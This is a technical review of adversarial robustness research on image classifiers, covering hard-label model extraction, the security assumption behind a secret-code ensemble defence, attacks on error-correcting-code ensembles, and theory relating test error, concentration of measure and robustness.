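*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) gave the first such method whose queries and computing time both grow only polynomially with the number of neurons. It works on fully connected networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative input and pass on any other input unchanged. The network is linear as long as no neuron switches between these two states, so the boundary between two classes stays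 flat until a neuron switches, where it bends.

The attacker finds a point on the boundary by repeated halving, follows the boundary until it bends, and measures the tilt on both sides of the bend. Several bends caused by the same first-layer neuron reveal the flat surface on which that neuron switches, which gives its weights except for their scale and sign. The scale does not affect the labels. To find the sign, the attacker moves away from the bend in both directions. Neurons in later layers tend to switch sooner on the side where the recovered neuron is active, so a vote over many bends determines the sign. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can compute the second layer's inputs and repeat the procedure.

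Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the steps on a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. The network labels only 52% of test images correctly, which is about what this simple design can achieve. Early layers needed a few thousand bends, and later ones could need millions. The demonstration took some shortcuts that a real attacker could not. It computed the tilts from the network's own parameters, skipped the slow step of working out which bends belong to the same neuron, and assumed at each layer that the earlier layers were known perfectly. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) has since made the skipped step several orders of magnitude faster and extended the approach to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

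It is disputed whether hard-label extraction is polynomial. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, trained 20-layer networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found neurons that almost never switch on or off. The probability of observing the rarest switches fell exponentially with depth. An attacker can safely miss a neuron that is always off, but one that is always on affects every later layer, and missing it can stop the attack. They infer such a neuron's effect from bends caused by the next layer, which yields a network that behaves like the original as long as the neurons that seemed always on or always off don't switch.

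The same three researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), were the first to completely extract trained deep networks from labels alone, without looking inside at any stage. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* describes their attack on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. They determined the signs by calculating from tilts already measured instead of using walks, so this step needed no further queries. The smaller networks, with about 13,500 parameters, took about 5 billion queries, and the larger ones about 106 billion. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs, though these were random noise, not pictures.

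These attacks also assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any real numbers as input at high precision. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would round away the tiny differences the attacks rely on. None of the four extraction papers attacks an ensemble with a secret code.

Their query counts are a poor guide to how long such a code would stay secret, however, because the attacker lacks only the splits and so has much less to find. Each classifier has 512 possible splits, and the order of the columns doesn't affect the vote, so an ensemble of 100 classifiers for ten classes has about 2³⁸⁸ possible codes. One answer can convey at most log₂ 11, or 3.46, bits, so identifying the code takes at least 113 queries. A real attack would need more, since many answers are predictable and the server's networks may differ from the attacker's copies even when the splits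 are the same, but nobody has proved that it would need billions.

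## Testing the proof's assumption

Every guarantee for the secret-code ensemble depends on the failure rate δ, the share of separating classifiers that a fixed perturbation fails to flip. Shi and colleagues assume that δ stays high enough as the number of classes grows. Their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 support this for most pairs of classes, but the assumption fails for many animal images when the target class is frog.

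### What the assumption says

Take an image x of class y and a wrong class t, and let f be a random binary classifier that gives y and t opposite signs. Assumption 1 states that for every perturbation ρ in P and every c > 0, there is a number N₀ such that

Pr[ f(x + ρ) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ 1 − 1/Nᶜ for all N ≥ N₀

The left-hand side is 1 − δ, so the assumption amounts to δ ≥ 1/Nᶜ once N is large enough. The failure rate δ can shrink as the number of classes N grows, but it must shrink more slowly than any inverse power of N. A constant rate of 0.3 meets the assumption, but a rate of 1/√N does not, because it falls below 1/Nᶜ for any c smaller than 0.5.

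The assumption covers every perturbation in P and, as Shi points out, puts no limit on the attacker's computing power.

No experiment with ten classes can confirm or refute the assumption, because N₀ can be any number. For example, a failure rate of 1/ln N meets the assumption, but for c = 0.1 the inequality holds reliably only from about 3 × 10¹⁵ classes. An experiment can still check the condition behind the bound for a fixed perturbation, which is that δ exceeds 2r for each image and each wrong class.

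The proof would also work under a weaker assumption. With r = 1/N, δ would only have to stay above 1/√N. For 100 classes, δ would be at least 0.1 and 2r would be 0.02, and about 2,900 classifiers would bring the Hoeffding bound for all 99 wrong classes down to 1%.

### What else the proof needs

Besides the assumption about δ, the proof relies on these conditions:

- The training data and the training algorithm are public, because the reduction needs both.
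- Training treats +1 and −1 symmetrically. Neural networks start from random weights, so this holds on average rather than for every training run.
- The columns are independent. Classifiers that share layers to save computing time do not meet this condition.
- P contains no perturbation that really turns the image into one of class t. A classifier that changes its answer for such an image is right to do so.
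- The threshold r shrinks in proportion to 1/N, in case δ shrinks too.

With a threshold of 1/N, the binary classifiers must become more accurate as the number of classes, N, grows. With 1,000 classes, fewer than one ensemble member in 1,000 can be wrong about an image. But the task gets harder with more classes, because each side of the split contains hundreds of them. Suppose a network identifies the right class out of 1,000 for 80% of images and then looks up that class's sign. About half of its mistakes still have the right sign, so it returns the wrong sign for about 10% of images, roughly 100 times the threshold.

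If δ stays above some constant, r can be constant too, and this difficulty disappears. The security of a realistic ensemble therefore depends on how large δ is in practice.

### Measuring the failure rate on digits

For the first version of their paper, Shi and colleagues trained 30 random binary classifiers on MNIST. They perturbed each test image towards each wrong digit with the one-step gradient-sign attack at a radius of 0.3, using an ordinary ten-class convolutional network as the substitute. They then counted how many classifiers changed their answer, among the roughly 15 that separated the true digit from the wrong one.

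The most successful attack, from 1 to 7, flipped 14% of the separating classifiers on average, a failure rate of 0.86. With 128 classifiers and r = 0.1, the Hoeffding bound for one wrong class would be below one in a trillion. But the bound applies to each image separately, and some images could be much more vulnerable than the average. Shi and colleagues therefore plotted the results image by image for the two most vulnerable pairs of digits, and even the worst images had flip rates far below 1.

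A weak attack could also explain these low rates. Shi and colleagues do not report how often the same perturbations made an ordinary ten-class network classify a 1 as a 7. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the protection comes from the random splits.

They also plotted results for a radius of 1, to show how robust the assumption is. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so this radius lets the attacker replace a 1 with a genuine 7. Nearly every accurate classifier that separates the two digits would then change its answer, and δ would be close to 0. The one-step attack does not search for such a replacement, so its success rate at this radius gives no information about the worst perturbation in P.

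### Why frogs broke the assumption

The attack was stronger on CIFAR-10. The first version of the paper again used 30 classifiers, with projected gradient descent at a radius of 8/255. For the thesis, Shi trained 40 classifiers and added the momentum attack. The substitute was a wide residual network, which is a large convolutional design. The binary classifiers used the same architecture with two outputs instead of ten.

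For most pairs of classes, the perturbations left enough classifiers unflipped for the assumption to hold. The exception was perturbing images of other animals so that they were classified as frogs, which had a particularly high success rate. In the thesis, deer were the most vulnerable. The first version of the paper states that the assumption fails for cats, deer and dogs perturbed this way.

In the first version, Shi and colleagues explain this by saying that people also see the classes in question as similar. In the thesis, Shi instead suggests that frogs are so distinct from the other nine classes that a network learns a separate frog detector whichever side of the split frogs are on. An attacker who triggers that detector would flip the output of almost any classifier that separates frogs from the original class.

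The detector explanation better fits the direction of the effect. If similarity were enough, turning dogs into cats should work at least as well, but Shi found that the assumption held for most images in that direction. Similarity may still matter, because the frog attack worked best on other animals. The experiment does not test either explanation directly.

Shi concludes that the assumption holds for most pairs of classes. That is not enough for the proof, because an attacker who will accept any wrong label can choose the weakest target. Suppose a perturbation towards "frog" flips 19 of the 20 classifiers that separate deer from frogs. The estimated δ is then 0.05, so r would have to be below 0.025. With that threshold, an ensemble of 32 classifiers would abstain whenever one member disagreed with the nearest codeword, and the bound would still be close to 1. The theorem offers no useful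 protection for such images at any practical threshold.

### How to test the assumption more directly

The attacks on both datasets used an ordinary ten-class network as the substitute. A stronger test would use random binary classifiers instead. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the standard way to attack a model with random components, called expectation over transformation. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws of the randomness:

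∇ₓ E[L(f, x)] ≈ (1/T) · ( ∇ₓL(f₁, x) + … + ∇ₓL(f_T, x) )

To attack the secret ensemble this way, the attacker would train the classifiers f₁ to f_T on random splits that put y and t on opposite sides, and follow their average gradient at each step. Testing the finished perturbation on new classifiers would give a much better estimate of the lowest δ an attacker can reach. Shi and colleagues did not run this test. Their results show how well one kind of transfer attack works, but the assumption covers every perturbation in P.

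The small number of classifiers also makes the estimates imprecise. Of the 40 in the thesis, about 20 separate any given pair of classes. If the attack's true failure rate for an image is 0.3, there is a 24% chance that at most four of the 20 classifiers resist, which would suggest a rate of 0.2 or less. At r = 0.1, that difference determines whether the bound covers the perturbation. Telling the two rates apart with a 5% chance of error in either direction would take about 200 classifiers that separate the pair.

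A much more complete measurement is possible for ten classes, because only 256 of the 512 splits separate any given pair of classes. Training neural networks on all 256 would take a lot of compute but is feasible. Researchers could compute perturbations on some of these splits and test them on the rest. They would need several networks per split, because two networks trained on the same split can respond differently to the same image.

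Measurements on ten classes can't show how δ changes as N grows, but an experiment on CIFAR-100 could start with ten classes and add more. A failure rate that stayed constant from 10 to 100 classes would be good evidence for the assumption, though not proof. If it fell steadily, the defender would have to reduce r too, and the binary classifiers might not be accurate enough for that.

### The full ensemble under attack

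Shi also tested complete ensembles, with M = 128 for MNIST and M = 32 for CIFAR-10. Using CleverHans, a public library of adversarial attacks, Shi trained a substitute with two fully connected layers and ten rounds of the Jacobian-based augmentation introduced by Papernot and colleagues, then ran the one-step attack on the substitute.

The library could not handle abstentions, so during this training the ensemble always returned the nearest class, and Shi applied the threshold only when scoring the results. The attacker therefore got a label for every query, which is more information than a real service would give. The ten rounds of queries also went beyond Theorem 4, which allows only one batch.

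Two curves for each dataset show accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack as r increases. Raising r turns some abstentions into labels. Since an abstention counts as wrong on clean images and as correct under attack, this can only raise clean accuracy and lower accuracy under attack.

On MNIST, both curves lie between about 80% and 100% for thresholds up to 0.3. For comparison, the ordinary network used as the substitute in the earlier digit experiment scored 61.6% in the library's own black-box test. So the ensemble seems to have helped, even at loose thresholds.

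On CIFAR-10, the accuracies cover a much wider range, from about 20% to 100%. Shi and colleagues describe accuracy under attack as good when r is low, but acknowledge that a low r reduces accuracy on clean images. To see how large this reduction can be, suppose that 32 classifiers are each wrong on 10% of clean images, independently of the others. At r = 1/16, the ensemble accepts at most one disagreement and labels only 16% of clean images. At r = 1/8, it labels 60%. Near r = 0.3, it labels almost all of them, but the bound is useless unless δ is above 0.6.

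The attack was weak by later standards. Fully connected networks classify CIFAR-10 images poorly, and repeated-step attacks with momentum and input diversity transfer much better than a single step. The attack also made no use of the ensemble's design. It therefore tests the defence against a standard attack from 2016, not against an attacker who uses everything the threat model allows.

### Ensembles whose codes are not secret

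Other researchers have tested similar ensembles much harder, but mostly with attackers who could see the code. The best-known example is a 2019 defence by Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami. They also trained binary classifiers on different splits of the classes, but their code was not secret and their ensemble did not abstain. To save computing time, they had groups of four classifiers share most of their layers. They reported 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attacks at a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255).

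Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to less than 5%. They became suspicious because the ensemble's reported accuracy was nearly 40% at a radius of 0.5, which allows an attacker to turn every pixel mid-grey and leave nothing to recognise. The high accuracy suggested that misleading gradients had weakened the attack.

The cause was in the code that combined the classifiers' outputs. It passed them through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, then took a logarithm and converted the results into probabilities. The attack's loss function then took another logarithm. This sequence is numerically unstable, so the computed gradients were unreliable.

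Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and used a simpler loss, which alone brought the accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, started each attempt from five random points, and kept any successful image found along the way. These changes brought the accuracy below 5%.

This result shows that the redundancy of a code gives little protection by itself. It does not refute Assumption 1, because the attacker knew every classifier and its split before choosing the perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues leave as an exercise whether the ensemble would be more robust if it answered only when all its outputs matched a codeword. This rule would be the strictest form of Shi and colleagues' threshold.

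Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, fixed the design by giving each classifier its own network. They used random codes but rejected any whose codewords or columns were too similar. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the most successful attack at a radius of 0.031, again with an attacker who could see the whole system.

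| Classifiers sharing layers | 16 columns | 32 columns | 64 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of four | 1.4% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| Groups of two | 7.1% | 11.7% | 12.0% |
| None | 26.4% | 25.0% | 23.6% |

Each of the nine ensembles classified between 85.8% and 90.2% of clean images correctly. The accuracy of an ensemble of 16 ordinary ten-class networks fell to almost 0% under the same attacks. The best ensemble's true robust accuracy is probably somewhat below 26.4%, because that figure is for a single attack and a real attacker could try several on each image.

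The benefit of separate networks matters for the secret ensemble because its proof requires independent columns. Philippon and Gagné also plotted how many classifiers each attack fooled. When classifiers shared layers, the attacks often flipped about as many outputs as the number that differ between two codewords. The output string was then probably close to a wrong codeword, so a threshold would not have helped. With separate networks, many attacks fooled just enough classifiers to change the nearest codeword. An abstaining ensemble would have rejected many of those images, although an attacker who knew about the threshold would have tried to fool more classifiers.

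Longer codes did not help the ensembles with separate networks. This is consistent with the bound for a fixed perturbation, in which extra columns help as long as δ is above 2r, because the bound applies only if the attacker chooses the perturbation before the coin tosses. A white-box attacker chooses it afterwards. Philippon and Gagné suggest that the short code did best because its columns differed more from one another.

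Adversarial training raised the 16-column ensemble's accuracy under attack from 26.4% to 41.6% but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 85.8% to 80.7%. It worked best when each classifier trained on perturbations computed against itself. Training on perturbations computed against the whole ensemble gave only 34.2% accuracy under attack, probably because those perturbations do not fool every member. Shi warns that adversarial training does not suit the secret ensemble, because the defender must raise r when the members are less accurate.

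Chou and Chen (2025), in *Contrastive ECOC*, had a network learn the code from the data instead of choosing it at random. On CIFAR-10, their most robust version scored 84.3% on clean images and 14.5% under projected gradient descent, compared with 0% under attack for a standard network. On German traffic signs, it scored 13.0% under attack but only 57.9% on clean images, against 92% for the standard network. They used standard attacks rather than ones designed for their method, so the accuracies under attack may be too high. A learned code is also a poor fit for a defence based on secrecy, since an attacker with the same data could probably learn a similar one.

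### Attackers who do not know the code

The most relevant evidence from outside Shi and colleagues' work is in *Beware the Black-Box*, which used substitute-model attacks to test nine defences, including Verma and Swami's ensemble with 32 columns and four networks. The attacker saw only the labels and trained an ordinary ten-class network, so the code was in effect hidden.

In the weakest attack, the attacker trained the substitute on the original data and sent no queries. In the others, the attacker had between 1% and 100% of the training images, asked the target to label them, and added new images by Jacobian-based augmentation. An attacker who starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images needs labels for 400,000 images over four rounds of training. The table shows how many images each model labelled correctly under the momentum attack.

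| Attacker | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, code ensemble | Fashion-MNIST, undefended | Fashion-MNIST, code ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No queries, all data | 38.4% | 38.1% | 35.1% | 43.6% |
| Queries, 1% of data | 79.3% | 93.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| Queries, 25% of data | 59.7% | 41.4% | 13.5% | 19.4% |
| Queries, 50% of data | 42.6% | 28.1% | 10.7% | 19.8% |
| Queries, 75% of data | 39.2% | 22.9% | 11.4% | 18.9% |
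| Queries, all data | 25.9% | 22.9% | 11.1% | 18.5% |

The code ensemble did worse than no defence against an attacker with at least a quarter of the CIFAR-10 data, but it helped a little on Fashion-MNIST. Part of the difference may come from the ensemble using smaller networks than the undefended model.

This result shows that hiding a code does not stop transfer by itself, so the secret ensemble may also be vulnerable. But the ensemble in this test lacked two features that the security proof depends on, separate networks and abstention. Without abstention, an ensemble always returns the nearest class, so an attacker only has to flip just over half of the classifiers that separate two classes. With abstention at r = 0.1, the attacker has to flip about 80% of them. The test therefore suggests that δ was often below 0.5 for this ensemble, but does not show whether it was below 0.2.

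Buffer Zones, another defence in the same study, is closer in design to the secret ensemble. It combines several classifiers, each applying its own secret transformation to the image, and returns a label only if they all agree. With eight classifiers, it withstood 92.6% of the momentum attacks on CIFAR-10, even when the attacker had all the training data and could send queries. But its accuracy on clean images was 75.7%, compared with 92.8% for the undefended network. These figures treat abstentions the same way Shi and colleagues' tests do.

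*Beware the Black-Box* suggests that abstaining also weakens the attack, because the attacker cannot train the substitute on images that the defence declines to label. Only two of the nine defences raised accuracy under attack by more than 25 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and both could abstain. Three of the paper's four authors had also helped to design Buffer Zones. The paper's attacker did not train substitutes with secret transformations of their own, but Shi and colleagues' threat model allows the corresponding attack on their ensemble, in which the attacker copies the whole design with fresh coin tosses.

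## Adversarial error and standard test error

A defence that resists attackers but often mislabels ordinary images is of little use. Shi and colleagues state that their ensemble avoids this conflict. They write that its adversarial error against an attacker with one batch of queries converges to twice the standard test error as the number of classes grows. Shi repeats the claim in the thesis, but writes "a constant multiple" instead of "twice" in the conclusion on the ensemble, and neither version follows from the proof.

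### Where the factor of two comes from

By Theorem 4, a perturbation that fools the ensemble must have a failure rate δ below a bound that approaches 2r as the number of classifiers grows. To avoid too many abstentions, the defender has to set r above the test error of the random binary classifiers. If r is only just above it, the bound on δ is about twice the test error, so the factor of two applies to δ, not to the adversarial error.

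Suppose each binary classifier is wrong 5% of the time on every image, and r = 0.06. The claim would put the adversarial error at about 10%. If the attacker's best perturbation makes 80% of the separating classifiers return the wrong class's sign, the outputs disagree with the wrong codeword in at least 10% of positions. This is more than r allows, so the adversarial error tends to 0 as the number of classifiers grows. If the perturbation makes 95% of the separating classifiers return that sign, the outputs disagree in only about 5% of positions, half of them because of mistakes by the other classifiers. This is within r, so the adversarial error tends to 100%, even though the test error is the same as before.

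Real images differ in how vulnerable they are. As M grows, the adversarial error tends to the share of images on which the attacker can push the disagreement rate below r. The theorem does not relate that share to the test error.

More accurate binary classifiers still make the ensemble more secure, because they allow a smaller r. The table shows this for 100 classifiers and one wrong class. For each test error, r is the smallest threshold that keeps abstentions on clean images below 0.5%, assuming the classifiers err independently and at the same rate on every image.

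| Binary test error | Smallest r | Flip rate at which the guarantee ends | Hoeffding bound at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 90% | 0.0003 |
| 5% | 0.12 | 76% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 62% | 0.49 |

Adversarial training works against this, because it usually makes a classifier less accurate on clean images. Both the paper and the thesis state at this point that robust training tends to decrease test error, but that must be a slip, since the argument only works if test error increases. Adversarial training could still help if it raised δ enough. The bound depends on δ/2 − r, so δ has to rise by at least two percentage points to offset each percentage point added to r.

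### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

Shi and colleagues thought that eliminating harmful perturbations was probably impossible. One of the papers they cite for this is *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), which starts from a simple fact about linear classifiers.

Take an image that a linear classifier labels correctly, at distance d from the boundary. Add Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the label. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t, the error rate under noise is

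μ = Φ(−d/σ)

and solving for the distance gives

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

For μ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33, so the boundary is 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise is σ√n for n pixel values, or about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. A linear classifier that fails on 1% of random changes of this length can therefore be fooled by a well-chosen change 24 times shorter. With only three values per image, the noise would typically have length 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error.

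Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula describes them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distances were mostly close to the formula's prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted.

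For individual images, the distance to the nearest error can differ a lot from the formula's prediction. In one ImageNet example, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. The formula puts the nearest such error at about 0.25, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.19. But an attack that accepted any wrong label succeeded at only 0.024. In a CIFAR-10 example, the nearest error found was at 0.159. The prediction given in the paper is 0.081, though the formula gives 0.115 for the stated error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04.

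The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of this argument to every classifier. Let μ be the share of noisy copies of an image that a classifier gets wrong, with μ below 1/2. Then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ). For a given μ, a flat boundary makes this distance largest, which is best for the defender.

The inequality concerns the noisy copies, not the clean image. The theorem is consistent with a classifier that is wrong only on inputs more than 5.71 from a clean CIFAR-10 image. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of the noisy copies fall in that region and most of the others are only about 0.2 from it, but the clean image is still 5.71 from the nearest error.

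Ford and colleagues found that all five networks they tested were close to the isoperimetric limit. Adversarial training moved errors further from the noisy images mainly by lowering the error rate in noise. Training on noisy images alone makes it hard to lower that rate. With σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### Two concentric spheres

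Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a similar result about the data themselves, without added noise. Their inputs lie on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere an input is on. The theorem covers any classifier that gets a share p of the inner sphere right, where p is at least 0.5. In n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error on that sphere is at most on the order of

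Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Almost the whole surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator. If the error region is a cap around one pole that covers just 1% of the surface, it reaches nearly to the equator, so most points on the sphere are close to the cap. An error region of the same size but any other shape is even closer to them on average.

With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to roughly 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in 10 million, a 100,000-fold improvement, raises the limit only to about 0.23.

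Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but an attack that moved points along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

This vulnerability is avoidable. A simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned the task perfectly with unlimited training data. With a million examples, it seemed just as good on random test points, and its estimated error rate was below one in 10 billion. But its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes, and an attacker could still find the errors.

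### Concentration of measure

The sphere is one case of a more general phenomenon, concentration of measure. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses it to prove a theorem about classifiers. For a distance b, let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from a set covering at least half of them. If a classifier's standard test error is greater than α(b), its robust error is more than 1/2 at radius b and at least 1 − α(b′) at radius b + b′.

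The first part follows by contradiction. Suppose at least half of the inputs were further than b from every error. All but a share α(b) of inputs would then lie within b of that half. But the errors make up a larger share than α(b), so at least one error would lie within b of that half, which contradicts the assumption.

On many high-dimensional distributions, α(b) shrinks very quickly. Suppose each input consists of n independent random features and the attacker may replace b of them. If the classifier is wrong on a share μ of inputs, the share within reach of an error is at least

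1 − exp(−b²/n) / μ

With 10,000 features and a test error of 1%, replacing 304 features (3%) is enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs. With a million features, the share needed falls to about 0.3%.

Photographs differ from this because their neighbouring pixels are closely related. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether the distribution of real images is concentrated enough for the theorem to matter. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) sets out to measure this, because a dataset's concentration limits how robust any imperfect classifier can be.

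A test on handwritten digits suggests that the limit can be loose. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a half-space that contained 1% of MNIST images but was an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary convolutional network with a test error of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Unlike points on a sphere, MNIST images vary much more in some directions than in others, so errors far out in one of those directions can be a long way from most images. Networks could therefore become much more robust on MNIST without becoming more accurate.

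### When a robust classifier exists

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They also use the word "concentrated", but in nearly the opposite sense, to mean that nearly all the data lie in a tiny part of the input space.

They prove that such concentration is necessary. Suppose the inputs are scaled to have length at most 1, and some classifier has a robust error of at most η at radius c. Every input it classifies robustly must lie at least c inside the region for its class. In n dimensions, removing a layer of thickness c from a region leaves at most a fraction exp(−nc) of its volume. At least one class must therefore have a fraction 1 − η or more of its inputs in what remains of its region. With n = 3,072 and c = 0.01, what remains is less than one part in 10 trillion of the region's volume.

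Concentration is not sufficient for a robust classifier to exist, since two classes could occupy the same small region. But one exists if each class has its own region and its inputs rarely come within 2c of another class's region. It assigns every point within c of a region to that region's class, after removing any overlaps.

Pal and colleagues use two classes on a sphere to illustrate how this avoids the impossibility results. The first class surrounds a point, at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the second is spread uniformly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary at distance 0.1 separates them. A perturbation of 0.01 can push only a tenth of the first class across the boundary, and in high dimensions hardly any of the second class is close enough to cross it. The robust error is therefore about 5% if the classes are equally common. An earlier impossibility theorem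 for the sphere gives no useful limit here because it depends on the highest density of the first class, which is infinite.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for a similar property in real images. They are not the group behind the *TRS* bounds. They measured the distance between two images by the largest difference in any one pixel value, and found the smallest such distance between images of different classes. Their datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

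| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training images | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. In every row, the classes are more than twice the attack radius apart.

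If the classes were more than 2c apart for all possible images, and not just those in the datasets, a classifier that returned the class containing the image nearest to the input would have zero standard test error and zero robust error. A perturbation of size c moves an image at most c from its own class, so the perturbed image would still be more than c from every other class.

That classifier requires every possible image of each class. With only a training set, it becomes something like a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the measurements don't show that this would work. A test image of a cat may be at least 0.22 from every dog in the training set and still be closer to one of those dogs than to any cat in the set.

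The two spheres also fit this pattern. They are 0.3 apart, so a classifier that checks whether an input is longer than 1.15 makes no mistakes on either sphere, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 fools it. This is consistent with the theorem of Gilmer and colleagues, which does not limit the distance for a classifier with no errors. The difficulty is learning such a classifier from examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that, for real data, the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that also work on new images, and that the amount of training data matters a great deal.

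### Learning a robust classifier from Gaussian data

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) gives an algorithm that provably learns a robust classifier when the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in n dimensions. The labels can be anything, even partly random.

A classifier has boundary profile K if, for every distance c, at most a share K·c of inputs lie within c of its decision boundary. For a flat boundary through the centre, K is about 0.8. The algorithm returns a classifier whose test error is at most η higher than that of the most accurate classifier with profile K. The share of inputs within a chosen radius c of the returned classifier's boundary is at most a constant times K·c. The robust error is at most the sum of this share and the test error.

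An older method fitted a polynomial to the labels and used its sign as the classifier. This was accurate enough, but the sign of a polynomial can change so often that a large share of inputs lies very close to a boundary. One remedy is to penalise polynomials that vary too much within distance c of an input, but computing that variation is NP-hard in the worst case.

Lange and colleagues avoid this by giving the polynomial Q an extra input a, which stands for a distance. They require, with only small violations allowed, that

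‖∇ₓQ(x, a)‖ ≤ ∂Q(x, a)/∂a

Moving a distance c from x then raises the value by at most as much as increasing a by c does. After some smoothing, the difference Q(x, c) − Q(x, −c) therefore limits how much the output varies near x, and the algorithm keeps this difference small on average. Finally, it draws a random cut-off between 0 and 1 and returns label 1 wherever the polynomial is above it.

The running time is n raised to a power of about K²/η² when K·c is no larger than η, up to constants and logarithmic factors. This is close to the best known running time for learning without robustness, so robustness adds little computing time in this setting. The algorithm is still far from practical, since the formula gives roughly 10³⁴⁸ steps with K = 1, η = 0.1 and 3,072 features.

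The isoperimetric inequality also limits the guarantee. If a boundary divides Gaussian inputs into equal halves, at least 68% of them lie within distance 1 of it, while a typical input with 3,072 features has length 55. The algorithm can therefore protect only against perturbations that are tiny compared with the input. Lange and colleagues extend the result to a broader family of bell-shaped distributions under an additional assumption about polynomial approximation, but neither version covers photographs.

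### Does robustness cost accuracy?

In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued that accuracy and robustness can inherently conflict. In their example, one strong feature equals the label except for occasional flips, and many weak features are each only slightly correlated with the label.

Suppose the strong feature, +1 or −1, is right 95% of the time. Each of 1,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. A classifier that adds up the weak features is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 can shift every average of +0.1 to −0.1, and the accuracy drops to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95% under the same attack, so the defender must give up some accuracy to be robust.

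Yang and colleagues reply that the trade-off is not intrinsic, because the classes in real image datasets seem to be well separated. In the example, the classes overlap, and the conflict arises only when the attacker can shift the weak features by at least the gap between their class averages.

Their measurements are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Even in a dataset of tens of thousands of examples from the distribution above, every two examples with different labels will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one of the 1,000 weak features. The dataset would easily pass the separation test, since 3 is far more than twice the attack radius of 0.2, yet no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on this distribution. In high dimensions, a finite sample can look well separated even when the classes overlap.

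In practice, robust training usually lowers standard test accuracy. The table shows some results from Yang and colleagues, who attacked each network with ten steps of projected gradient descent at the usual radius. TRADES is a training method that penalises changes in the network's output near each training image.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Restricted ImageNet, clean | Restricted ImageNet, attacked |
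|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 7.9% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 90.3% | 82.3% |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 48.6% | 88.9% | 82.1% |

On MNIST, adversarial training cost almost nothing.

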